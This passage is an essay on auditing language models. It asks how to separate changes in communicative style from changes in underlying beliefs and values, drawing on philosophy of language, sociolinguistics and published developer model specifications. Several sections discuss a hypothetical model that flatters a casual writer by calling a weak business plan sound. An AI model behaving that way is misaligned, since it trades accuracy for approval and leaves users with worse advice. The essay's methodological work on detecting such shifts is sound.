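# Separating communicative style from underlying commitments when auditing a language model's values

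## Changing style while keeping values: the question and the terms

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write from very large amounts of text. The same model can write warmly or curtly, casually or formally, in English or in Hindi. An auditor, anyone who checks a model's behaviour for its developer, a regulator or the public, may want to know whether the model's beliefs and values stay the same when its style changes. The auditor usually has only the model's writing to go on, and the same words convey both style and substance.

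Suppose two people send a chatbot the same business plan for a neighbourhood bakery. The plan's one serious fault is that rent would take 45% of forecast sales. One person writes a casual lower-case message with a joke about sourdough and asks for thoughts. The other writes a formal paragraph requesting an assessment. The first gets a short, friendly reply that compliments the shop's name, then warns that the rent looks far too high and suggests holding off on the lease. The second gets a page under headings, with no compliment, that identifies rent as the main weakness and advises against signing on the present terms. The replies differ in greeting, length, headings and softening, but these are only differences of style, because both people learn that the plan is weak, why it is weak and what to avoid doing next.

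Now suppose the model tells the casual writer that the plan is sound and still tells the formal writer that it is weak. This is a change of judgment, because the two assessments contradict each other. One of the writers may sign a lease based on the assessment they received.

Many replies would fall between these cases. If the model tells the casual writer that rent is "something to keep an eye on", the softer wording begins to weaken the warning. Shortening a reply from a page to four lines changes only its style, unless the cut removes the sentence about rent. The two messages may also differ in content. If the casual writer mentions that the bakery is a daydream for retirement, while the formal writer has a loan interview on Friday, the model has good reason to stress different things. A clean comparison keeps the facts and the purpose fixed and changes only the wording.

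### The terms

Register is a variety of language suited to a situation, such as casual chat or a technical report. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in tying register to a text's purpose, audience, mode (speech or writing) and circumstances of production. To measure register, the researchers counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary that Biber listed in 1988, such as contractions and first-person pronouns. They had seven openly available models write in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. They then measured how far the models' feature counts were from those of human texts, with the distance between two samples of human writing as the baseline. The models deviated from this baseline in every set-up, and which model came closest depended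 on the register, not on the model's size.

An auditor could use such counts to confirm that two replies differ in register without first deciding which gives better advice. But the counts do not completely separate style from content. Biber's list includes hedges and modal verbs such as "might" and "must", and "the rent might be too high" is a weaker claim than "the rent is too high".

Style is how a particular text or writer communicates something, including tone, formality, length and format. It differs from register, which is tied to a kind of situation, so two replies in the same casual register can differ in style, one chatty and one terse. Philosophers disagree about where style ends and substance begins.

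Applying the words "belief" and "value" to a model doesn't require assuming that it is conscious. A belief is something the model treats as true, both in what it asserts and in how it reasons. A value is something the model gives weight to when it recommends or chooses, especially when two good things conflict. In the bakery case, one belief is that rent at 45% of sales will sink a small shop, and one value is putting the owner's savings ahead of the owner's mood.

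A commitment is a belief or value that reliably shapes what a model asserts, recommends and does. A model that warns the formal writer about the rent but encourages the casual one therefore has no commitment to candour about money. An expressed value is one that a reader or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) sees in a response, whether or not it reflects a lasting commitment. Classifiers can pick up manner as well as values. One scale in Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), for example, runs from emotional warmth to rigor, and the two good bakery replies might well score differently on it.

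We also need technical terms for the places where someone can change a model's style or look for the commitments behind it. A model's weights are the huge set of numbers that training adjusts and that its behaviour depends on. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Because it alters the weights, fine-tuning a model on friendly replies changes how it writes in every later conversation.

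A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. A company can rewrite it overnight without changing the model's weights. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares unofficial copies of the prompts for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Both prompts forbid bullet points when the model declines a task, on the grounds that the extra care "helps soften the blow". The newer one also rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because formatting makes a conversation sound more formal. These instructions concern manner, since the model still declines the task with or without bullet points.

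Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They change with every input. Researchers with access to the network can record them and, in some experiments, alter them.

### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, hopes to give the model. In a passage headed "Resilience and consistency across contexts", it says that Claude's character and values "should remain fundamentally stable" across creative writing, philosophy, technical work and difficult emotional conversations. Claude can adapt its tone, being more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical discussion. The constitution dates from January 2026. Anthropic keeps the current text on its website, and the preface there in late November was almost word for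 word the same as the January version.

The passage gives an auditor less guidance than it first appears to. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to people who keep the same nature while they adjust their "style, language, or content" to the listener. Because that list includes content, a difference in what the two bakery replies contain is not in itself a departure from the constitution. An auditor would have to show that the difference comes from a shift in values. Askell and colleagues also hope Claude keeps its warmth and playful wit across its interactions, along with a deep commitment to honesty, yet they give playfulness as an example of something that may vary with the setting. Presumably they mean that the trait persists while its display varies, which is reasonable to want but hard to check from a single reply.

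OpenAI draws the line differently in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document includes hard rules as well as defaults that users and developers can override. The defaults for tone and style are "implicitly steerable", which means that the model may adapt them to cues without being asked. Only explicit instructions can override the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI writes "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

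The rule is fairly clear in the bakery example. A joke about sourdough is an implicit cue, so it may make the reply friendlier but must not lead the model to call a weak plan sound. If the writer explicitly asked for the strongest case for the plan, a one-sided answer would be legitimate because everyone could see why it was one-sided.

One of OpenAI's examples also involves a business plan, for a tobacco company. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model starts directly on the plan. In the reply it marks as a violation, the model first raises ethical concerns that the user ought to address. OpenAI treats that opening as a breach of its principle that the model should assume good intentions, though someone scoring tone might record it as a stiff preamble. What a reply puts first can therefore count as substance.

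OpenAI has since revised the document around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, the model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company explains honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that it may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The revision also drops most of the detailed rules about style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*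 (2026) reports that, according to the changelog, style should now follow users' preferences more closely. If the models learn this, auditors should expect style to vary more between users without any change in values.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the revision kept the difference between implicit and explicit steering, but objects to one part of the cut. Earlier versions had whole sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, and OpenAI removed much of this, describing the change as retiring style guidance. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," Mowshowitz writes. The objection seems right about love of humanity, since a model that cared about people would give different advice as well as phrase it differently. Curiosity is less clear, because it might amount to a habit of asking follow-up questions,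 or it might determine whether the model checks the rent figure.

Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI, which writes rules of action, with Anthropic, which emphasizes character and virtue. This difference affects what an auditor would count as a failure. One flattering verdict on a bad plan is enough to break OpenAI's rule, but a claim about stable character needs evidence from many varied conversations.

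Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, which helps to write example conversations and rank possible responses against it, but the company warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. One reason OpenAI had given in March is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. So a model that learned candour mostly from formal requests could, in principle, stop being candid when someone writes casually.

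### Two ways for an auditor to be wrong

An auditor can mistake a change of manner for a change of values. For example, an auditor comparing the two good bakery replies might notice a compliment in only one and report that the model favours casual writers. The developer may respond to this false alarm by flattening the model's tone, which removes a friendliness people found useful, or by training the supposed bias away. Askell and colleagues observe that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, which might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Training away a harmless difference in style could therefore change the model's values.

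The opposite error is to mistake a change of values for a change of style. Here the model does call the weak plan sound when the request is casual, and the auditor attributes this to friendliness. Sycophancy, which is sacrificing accuracy or sound judgment to agree with or flatter a user, is especially easy to miss because it looks like warmth. The error harms the bakery's owner first. If it persists, everyone who writes casually gets worse advice than everyone who writes formally, and none of them can tell, because each person sees only one reply. Askell and colleagues accept that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and they want humans to be able to find and correct these before they spread. An auditor who dismisses signs of these problems as personality removes that safety check.

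Trying to catch every change in values tends to produce more false alarms. An auditor who treats every difference in wording as suspect will miss little but constantly raise false alarms, while one who waits for a flat contradiction will overlook a warning weakened to "something to keep an eye on". In a safety audit, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because people can recheck flagged replies before anyone retrains the model.

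### The logic of an invariance test

An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. For the bakery, the auditor writes a casual and a formal version of the request, keeping the plan and the stated purpose identical. The auditor then collects many replies to each version, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and records each reply's verdict separately from its tone. The rate at which two replies to the same version agree is called repeat agreement, and the auditor compares it with the rate of agreement between versions. Suppose the model calls the plan weak in 90% of replies to the formal request and 30% of replies to the casual one. Two formal replies picked at random then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), two casual replies agree 58% of the time, and a formal and a casual reply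 agree only 34% of the time. If register made no difference, all three figures would be the same, apart from sampling error. The auditor also needs a positive control, which is a model known to hold different values or a prompt known to make a model express them. A system prompt that orders the model to encourage every founder would work. If the test can't distinguish that model from the ordinary one, then finding no difference between the casual and formal replies is not evidence that the model's values stayed the same.

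A model that praised every plan in both registers would easily pass the comparison between them. Invariance shows that a judgment stayed the same under the changes tested, but it does not show whether the judgment was good or would survive other changes. Researchers have therefore gathered several kinds of evidence. They reword and translate questions, and they use prompts or fine-tuning to make a model warmer or colder and then measure what else changes. They study the values that deployed models express in real conversations, where the facts are not held constant. Some also examine activations to find out whether tone and values are separate inside the network or whether changing one shifts the other.

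## Philosophical accounts of where style ends and substance begins

Before running an invariance test, an auditor has to decide which differences should not matter. Philosophers and linguists have long argued about where to draw that line, and four of their accounts supply, or at least imply, a test for whether two sentences differ only in style. The tests give different results even for a plain pair like this one, which a model might write about the bakery:

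- Formal: "The name is good and the rent is too high."
- Casual: "The name's good but the rent's too high."

The casual version contracts "is" twice and has "but" where the formal one has "and". Nothing else differs.

### Same thought, different colouring

The German logician Gottlob Frege used "thought" for the part of a sentence's meaning that can be true or false. He held, for example, that "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, although "cur" conveys contempt. He called this difference colouring.

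Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, gathers Frege's scattered remarks into a few rules. A word's colouring adds nothing to what the speaker asserts and doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. For example, calling a dog a "cur" doesn't change whether it howled. It follows, though Frege never says so outright, that two sentences differing only in colouring are logically equivalent.

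A first test for the auditor is therefore whether any facts could make one sentence true and the other false. By this test, the two bakery sentences differ only in style, because both are true if the name is good and the rent is too high, and both are false otherwise.

Frege counts many things as colouring, including the choice between "walk", "stroll" and "saunter", the switch from active to passive, and the addition of "it is true that" to a sentence. Sander would add differences in register, such as that between "sweat" and "perspiration", but doubts that Frege ever discusses such pairs.

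Michael Dummett took Frege to mean that colouring consists of images in the hearer's mind, which nobody else could check. If that were right, an auditor could hardly study colouring. Sander replies that Frege's remarks of this kind mostly concern poetry, and that the word "cur" gets its effect from a shared convention. Readers should therefore largely agree on what a coloured word conveys.

Reports of belief raise a harder problem. Someone can believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are, so swapping the two words can apparently turn a true report into a false one, even though they are supposed to contribute the same thought. Sander mentions this problem but does not try to solve it. It matters for auditing because an auditor's findings are reports of belief. "The model believes the plan is weak" and "the model believes the plan is a dud" might not be the same finding, and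 the problem gets harder when the model answers in two languages.

In *The Causal Theory of Perception*, Grice (1961) discusses the sentence "She was poor but she was honest", which implies some contrast between poverty and honesty. The sentence would be false if she were rich and dishonest, whether or not the contrast exists. Grice calls this implication detachable because replacing "but" with "and" removes it without changing what the speaker asserts. A speaker who adds "though I don't mean there is any contrast" sounds odd, because they have gone out of their way to imply a contrast and then withdraw it.

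Grice later called such implications conventional implicatures, which a speaker conveys through the meaning of a word without strictly saying them. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave". The word "therefore" commits the speaker to the view that bravery follows from being English, but Grice would not call the sentence strictly false if it doesn't follow.

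By this standard the two bakery sentences say the same thing, but the casual one also conveys a contrast. The contrast is harmless here, since anyone can see that a good name is a reason to go ahead and a ruinous rent is a reason not to. If the casual sentence is reversed, it becomes "The rent's too high but the name's good." This is true in exactly the same circumstances as the other two, yet it reads as encouragement, because what follows "but" usually conveys the speaker's overall judgment. An auditor who checked only truth conditions would find no difference between a warning and encouragement to sign, so I think Frege's test is not enough by itself for judging advice.

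Frege noticed that "but" hints at something. Sander uses this to reject the common view that colouring is just an older name for conventional implicature, since only some colourings hint. A French speaker who says "tu" to an old friend is following a social rule, not informing the friend that they are friends, whereas someone who writes "but" always conveys a contrast. Sander admits that intuitions about the pronouns are shaky and that a broader notion of communication would include them. Even so, the division is more useful to an auditor than the whole category of colouring. An auditor who applied it would ignore the contractions in the bakery pair and examine the "but".

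### Several ways of saying the same thing

Sociolinguists, who study how speech varies with social setting, approached the question through recordings. New Yorkers sometimes pronounce the "r" at the end of a word or before a consonant and sometimes drop it. *The Linguistic Variable as a Structural Unit* (Labov, 1966) reports a pattern in this variation, which earlier observers had called haphazard. The evidence came from interviews with 157 adults drawn from a survey of the Lower East Side.

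It was difficult to get casual speech from people who knew they were being interviewed, so Labov asked about childhood rhymes and times when they had nearly been killed. He counted a passage as casual only if a separate cue, such as laughter or a change of tempo, confirmed it. One 37-year-old seamstress pronounced the "r" 2% of the time in casual speech, 26% in careful speech and 58% when reading aloud, though pronouncing it or not didn't change which word she was saying.

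Labov called a feature of this kind a linguistic variable. Hoenisch, in *The Sociolinguistic Variable*, gives the linguist Ralph Fasold's textbook definition of a variable as a set of socially significant alternative ways of saying the same thing. By this definition, two forms are variants if they say the same thing and the choice between them depends on who is speaking and where. The first condition is easy to check for sounds. Labov wrote that variants of the vowel in words such as "talk" and "office" made no difference from "the standpoint of cognitive function". Listeners can still learn something about the speaker from them. In a summary of a 2017 article written with Penelope Eckert, Labov notes that social meaning is clearest in how the same person's pronunciation varies between settings.

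The contractions in the bakery pair pass this test, but the "but" may not. Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, objects that above the level of pronunciation we can't assume two variants mean the same thing, because words and constructions, unlike single sounds, have meanings of their own. Lavandera starts from Labov's question of why anyone says anything, and observes that "why" can also mean "what for". Someone who picks "but" over "and" may do so to express a contrast, in which case the two words serve different purposes even if they often fit in the same place.

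The objection leaves open that some constructions mean the same, but it puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who treats two as equivalent. Romaine (1981), in *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, called the extension from sounds to syntax premature because no existing theory was developed enough to handle syntactic variation. For Romaine, the most serious unresolved question was what kind of theory of meaning the work should rest on.

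An auditor of written replies can treat fewer differences as purely stylistic than Labov could, because text has no pronunciation. Those that remain are things like contractions, spelling, capital letters and some punctuation. Nearly everything else that makes a reply formal or casual, including many of the features on Biber's list, lies in its words and grammar. Replies that differ in those features may also differ in meaning, so someone has to read them to judge whether they still say the same thing.

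### Style as a signature

The first two accounts both assume that what is said can be separated from how it is said. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected this assumption in his 1975 essay "The Status of Style" because subject is involved in style "in more ways than one". He also denied that style depends on a conscious choice among alternatives, or that every difference in ways of writing is a difference of style. On this view, a feature is stylistic because it is characteristic of an author, period, place or school, much as a signature is.

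What someone habitually talks about can be part of their style. Two business advisers might be equally accurate, but one always ends up discussing cash and the other customers. A reader who knew them both could tell which of them wrote an unsigned report from its subject alone.

This test requires many replies, because a single pair of sentences can't show what is characteristic of a model. If the model says "but" whenever it turns from praise to criticism, the habit is part of its style, and so is the contrast that "but" expresses. Both bakery sentences also begin with the name. If the model always looks for something to praise first, that is part of its style too, but an auditor who compared only these two sentences would miss it because they share it. An odd phrase that appears only once might be purely a matter of manner and still not belong to the model's style.

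Goodman's account of style is useful in practice for studying language models because it doesn't depend on conscious choice, so an auditor can apply it without deciding whether a model intends anything. But it classifies features by how regular they are, which is the wrong basis for deciding what to ignore. If a model flatters every founder who writes to it, flattery is part of its style, but the founders still get bad advice. An auditor who accepts the account therefore can't dismiss a behavior just because it is part of the model's style.

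### Style as a view of what matters

Nussbaum (1990) goes further in *Love's Knowledge*, a collection of papers on literature and moral philosophy. She argues that the form of a text expresses a sense of what matters and what doesn't, so a style can make claims of its own. A 1983 passage, reproduced in The Floating Library's *Refusing to make any simplifying theoretical statements*, gives the example of a philosopher who might write that human life is too complex for theory, but in prose so tidy and abstract that the style suggests the reverse. Nussbaum, paraphrasing the philosopher Cora Diamond, adds that a novel can make a claim about life that would be lost if it were restated in another kind of text.

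The test, then, is whether restating one text in the manner of the other would lose or contradict anything. With the bakery pair, it would lose something, because "and" gives the name and the rent equal weight, while "but" ranks them. The contractions matter a little too, since they make a decision about someone's savings sound like a matter for casual conversation. By this test the two sentences differ in more than style, and it is hard to think of a pair that wouldn't.

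The best reply is that this holds for literature far more than for everyday advice. A novelist works over every sentence, and the reader spends days with the book and attends to how it is told. *Loves Knowledge*, a critical review in Philosophy Now, takes Nussbaum to believe that only novels like those of Henry James have the emotional force and subtlety that moral life needs. If so, her theory was built for a very unusual kind of writing. The bakery's owner reads four lines to learn about the lease and would make the same decision after either version, so whatever is lost in paraphrase may not be worth keeping.

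I think the reply succeeds for a single answer to a practical question, but it is weaker when someone encounters the same style every day. A student whose essays always come back with a bulleted list of defects may come to think of writing as the removal of defects, even though no single list contains that claim. Someone auditing a tutor or a companion app therefore has some reason to take Nussbaum seriously, and much more reason than someone auditing one-off business advice.

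### Warmth, bluntness, order and hedging

Developers and users mostly describe a model's style in everyday terms, such as whether it is warm or blunt, whether it hedges, and what it puts first. Each of these descriptions combines several things that the four accounts treat differently.

Warmth can come from tone or from praise. Frege mentions "regrettably" and "fortunately" as words that speakers often use to act on the hearer's feelings without adding to what they assert, and "I'm afraid" before bad news is much the same. A compliment such as "The name is lovely" asserts something that can be false, so by Frege's test it is substance, even if the model means it kindly. For the sociolinguists, "hi" and "good morning" are nearly two ways of saying the same thing, but a reply with a compliment and a reply without one are not. Goodman could count both the greeting and the compliment as style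 if the model uses them habitually. For Nussbaum, warmth of either sort conveys that the reader's feelings deserve attention, which is a view about what matters.

Praise can also mislead even when it is entirely true. Grice imagines a tutor who reports only that a philosophy student, Jones, "has beautiful handwriting and his English is grammatical." The tutor's colleagues will conclude that Jones is no good at philosophy. Unlike the contrast implied by "but", this implication doesn't depend on a particular word, and the tutor would convey it by stating the same facts in any other way. It does depend on the setting. Similarly, a model that thinks a plan is hopeless might truthfully praise only the shop's name and the layout of the menu. A banker might understand the implied criticism, but a hopeful founder may hear only praise and miss the warning. Whether training a model to be warmer also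 makes its judgments worse is a separate, empirical question.

Bluntness that consists of harsh words works much like "cur". "This plan is a dud" can deliver the same verdict as "this plan is not viable", with some added contempt. Frege would call the contempt colouring, and Sander's division would put it among the colourings that communicate something. Bluntness can also mean leaving out padding, which is less of a concern. Among the maxims that Grice says speakers normally follow, "be brief" comes under Manner, which covers how people say things, while the rule against saying what you believe to be false comes under Quality. Grice observes that people generally judge long-windedness more mildly than falsehood.

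Blunt replies often drop more than padding. "Don't sign" leaves out the reason, which is a separate thought. It may also serve a different purpose from "I'd hold off for now", which leaves room to sign later, and Lavandera's objection applies directly to such a pair. A signature test would check only whether the model is usually this curt. Curtness could show respect for a reader who can take bad news, or indifference to how the reader feels, and the words alone may not be enough to tell which.

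What a reply mentions first seems to be purely a matter of style. Frege thought that a sentence about one person giving another a document expresses the same thought in the active and in the passive, although the passive puts the document first. Some scholars think the passive hints at what the topic is. Sander disagrees, arguing that the passive may be proper only when the thing put first is the topic, without the speaker meaning to communicate that it is. Grice also places "be orderly" under Manner, his category for how something is said.

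This seems right about single sentences of that kind and wrong about a lot of advice. "Renegotiate the rent and sign the lease" and "sign the lease and renegotiate the rent" mention the same two actions, but readers take the order of mention as the order of action, and an owner who follows the second version loses their bargaining power. A warning in the sixth paragraph of a long reply is still an assertion, but a busy reader may never reach it. Nussbaum's account fits everyday writing best here, because what comes first in a reply indicates what its reader should care about. OpenAI seems to accept something similar in its tobacco-company example, where it treats an opening paragraph of ethical concerns as a breach of principle. If a model always opened with such concerns, the habit would be both style and subject matter in Goodman's sense.

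Hedging is the only feature that is partly substance on every account. "The rent might be too high", unlike "the rent is too high", can be true even if the rent turns out to be fine, so the two sentences express different thoughts and are not two ways of saying the same thing. A writer who hedges habitually has a style that is recognisable partly from what they say about their own uncertainty. For Nussbaum, prose full of qualifications would express a view about how much anyone can know.

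Some hedges seem not to change the claim, as in "the rent looks too high to me". Grice examined a similar sentence, "it looks red to me". The remark is odd when a speaker makes it in front of a British pillar box in normal daylight, because it suggests that someone doubts or denies that the box is red. Grice traces this suggestion to a general rule that people should not make a weaker statement instead of a stronger one without good reason. A listener therefore infers that the speaker wasn't in a position to make the stronger statement. The inference comes from the weakness of the claim, so rewording the same claim in another register will not remove it. But the speaker can cancel it by adding "and I have no doubt about it".

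How confident a reply sounds can determine what its reader does. Suppose the bakery's owner would gain £20,000 from the lease if the rent proved manageable and lose £60,000 if it didn't. Signing is profitable on average only if the chance that the rent is too high is below 25%, where the expected gain (0.75 × £20,000) equals the expected loss (0.25 × £60,000). If the owner takes "is too high" to mean a 90% chance and "might be too high" to mean a 20% chance, they would sign only after reading the second wording.

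Hedging is only partly a matter of substance, because some hedges are just polite convention. "You might want to hold off on the lease" is a common way of telling someone to hold off, and a reader who knows the convention will take it as firm advice. Another reader might take it as an idle suggestion. So an auditor can't determine how much confidence a reply conveys by counting uses of "might", because that confidence depends on how the reply's likely readers would interpret it.

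### Fixing the boundary before testing

The auditor has to write down which differences will count before looking at any replies. An auditor who decides after seeing the results can too easily dismiss an awkward difference as "tone" or call a harmless one a change of values. For the bakery, a workable list would include the verdict on the plan, the reasons for that verdict, the confidence a reader would take from it, the recommended action and whether the owner will see the main warning. Greetings, contractions, headings and length would count as style unless they changed something on the list. The original pair passes this test because both sentences tell the owner that the rent is the problem, but the reversed sentence, "the rent's too high but the name's good", fails.

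The list borrows from several accounts but follows none of them completely. It is based on what a reader would take from a reply, as Grice's approach suggests, but it doesn't require the model to have intended anything. It also includes prominence under substance, but doesn't imply that every contraction expresses a view of life.

Other audits would need different lists. A regulator checking whether a bank's chatbot states its fees correctly could rely mostly on Frege's test, but would also need to consider implicature if the worry were true statements that mislead. Someone checking whether a company had quietly replaced one model with another would want Goodman's signature, which includes many of the habits that the bakery audit leaves out.

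The four accounts can't settle the choice because they address different questions. Frege wanted to isolate the part of meaning that logic needs, and Labov wanted to explain why New Yorkers' speech varied. Goodman asked what makes a style recognisable, and Nussbaum asked what novels can teach moral philosophy. None of them asked which differences would harm the person receiving an answer, which depends on who that person is and what they are about to do. An auditor of business advice can reasonably ignore a missing word of sympathy, but the same omission could be the most important finding in an audit of a chatbot for bereaved people.

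## When two answers express the same belief or value

After deciding which differences count, an auditor still has to infer what a model believes from what it writes. If a model writes "the rent is too high" in English, it seems safe to conclude that the model believes the rent is too high. If it answers in Hindi, the auditor translates the reply and draws the same conclusion. The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a case in which these two steps lead to a contradiction, even though both seem obvious.

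### Pierre and London

In *A Puzzle about Belief*, Kripke (1979) imagines Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French. Pierre has heard good things about London, which he calls Londres, and he says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating between the two languages. He learns to call the city London, and he says "London is not pretty." He doesn't retract what he said in French, because he assumes that Londres is a different city.

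Two principles connect Pierre's words with his beliefs. The disquotation principle holds that if a normal speaker of a language sincerely assents to a sentence after reflection, the speaker believes what the sentence says. "Sincerely" excludes lying, irony and acting. The translation principle holds that if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is true as well. The contradiction then takes five steps:

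1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie."
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty."
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre now seems to hold contradictory beliefs. He could be a brilliant logician and still not find the mistake, because he lacks a piece of information about a city. A stronger form of disquotation adds that a speaker who isn't reticent and doesn't assent to a sentence doesn't believe it. Pierre won't assent to "London is pretty", so he doesn't believe that London is pretty, but by step 3 he does. This is worse, because the observer's own description of Pierre is now contradictory.

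Kripke considers four ways to describe what Pierre believes and rejects them all. If we ignore what Pierre says in French, we have to say he changed his mind when he moved, though he still says the same things in French. If we ignore his English, we deny him a belief that we grant to neighbours who talk just as he does. If an electric shock erased his memories of his French past, he would be exactly like those neighbours, but losing memories can't give anyone a new belief. Ignoring both languages has both problems, and accepting both means wrongly calling him inconsistent.

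The puzzle doesn't depend on translation either. Peter, who speaks English, hears of a pianist called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski and doesn't realize he is the same man. Peter assumes that politicians are unmusical, so he denies that Paderewski had musical talent.

Some philosophers think the mistake is reporting beliefs too mechanically. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* argues that people express their beliefs only roughly, so a correct translation of Pierre's sentence doesn't settle how to report his belief. Perhaps he believes only that the parts of London he has seen in pictures are pretty. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* goes further and argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to him. On either view, an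 auditor couldn't infer a belief from a single translated sentence.

An auditor could easily encounter a case like Pierre's. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same painkiller. Suppose a model warns heavy drinkers about acetaminophen in English but tells them in Hindi that paracetamol is harmless. The two principles imply that the model holds contradictory beliefs, but it may have failed to connect the names. The auditor should therefore ask, in both languages, whether the two names refer to the same drug. If the model says yes and still gives both answers, its contradiction, unlike Pierre's, can't be explained by a failure to connect the names.

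Most of this risk comes from names of people, places, laws, medicines and species. Kripke thinks that someone who learned "happy" and "heureux" separately would realise on reflection that they mean the same, but might well wonder whether a "lapin" is a rabbit or some similar animal. Refusals need care too, because the stronger principle does not apply to reticent speakers. A model that answers in English and declines in Hindi may hold the same belief in both languages.

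The puzzle also applies to values. In *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, McGinn imagines that Pierre reads a French book that makes him want to visit Londres and an English book that makes him want to avoid London. So a model could recommend a charity under its Hindi name and warn against it under its English name without having two sets of values.

### Whether there is one right translation

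Kripke takes it for granted that "Londres" means London. W. V. Quine doubted that even ordinary translations are uniquely correct. He argued that a translator with only speakers' behaviour to go on could write rival translation manuals that fit everything the speakers do and still conflict with one another. "Lapin" could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Pointing at an animal won't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages. Quine concluded that no further fact makes one manual right. If he was right, whether a Hindi reply and an English reply express the same belief depends partly on the choice of manual.

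In practice, shared use narrows the choice of translation manual. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that an interpreter of an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room. Translating those sentences limits what the same words can mean elsewhere. The remaining manuals may still differ on rabbit stages, but an auditor needs them to match only on what would change a finding. Under any of them, the bakery owner learns that the rent is a reason not to sign.

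This doesn't refute Quine, and it works less well for words that express values. The Hindi word "sharm" can mean shame, shyness or modesty. If a model praises someone's sharm, the translator has to choose between English words for different qualities, and more than one fits ordinary use.

Shared use also doesn't help with Pierre, who uses "London" and "Londres" exactly as everyone else does. Kripke notes that Quine's problem is too many acceptable translations, whereas in Pierre's case the standard translation gives no acceptable report of what he believes. To say more about Pierre, or about a model like him, we need an account of what it is to hold a belief.

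### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to act, think and react as someone who believes it typically would. A person who believes that a shop's rent is ruinous will say so when asked, advise against signing the lease, include the rent in a budget and be surprised if the shop thrives. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), which criticises the account, explains that a believer can match this pattern, or stereotype, more or less closely.

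In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but behave as though they assumed otherwise. He treats them as in-between cases, in which it isn't quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. A model that warns about the rent in English and plays it down in Hindi would be in between in the same way. The auditor would report what it does in each language and would not ask which answer gives its real belief.

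That is an honest way to report a mixed result, but it doesn't explain why the result is mixed. Schwitzgebel calls the account superficial, in contrast to "deep" accounts that identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. The stereotypes in his *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* also include conscious experiences, which a model may not have, and an auditor can test only the other parts of a stereotype.

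On interpretive accounts, whose best-known defender is Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it has them and acts rationally on them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave nine models up to 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For every case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts, using three to ask how likely something was and thirteen to ask for a decision that depended on it.

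They then supposed that each case had one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief. For each decision prompt, the chance that the model chooses to act follows

logit(chance of acting) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The constants α and β belong to the prompt, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. The model is as likely to act as not when logit(z) = −α/β, which gives its decision threshold. This is a demanding hypothesis, because a single number per case has to account for all 16 answers.

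Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number, z, for each case from a model's answers to one kind of prompt, then used it to predict the model's answers to the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions.

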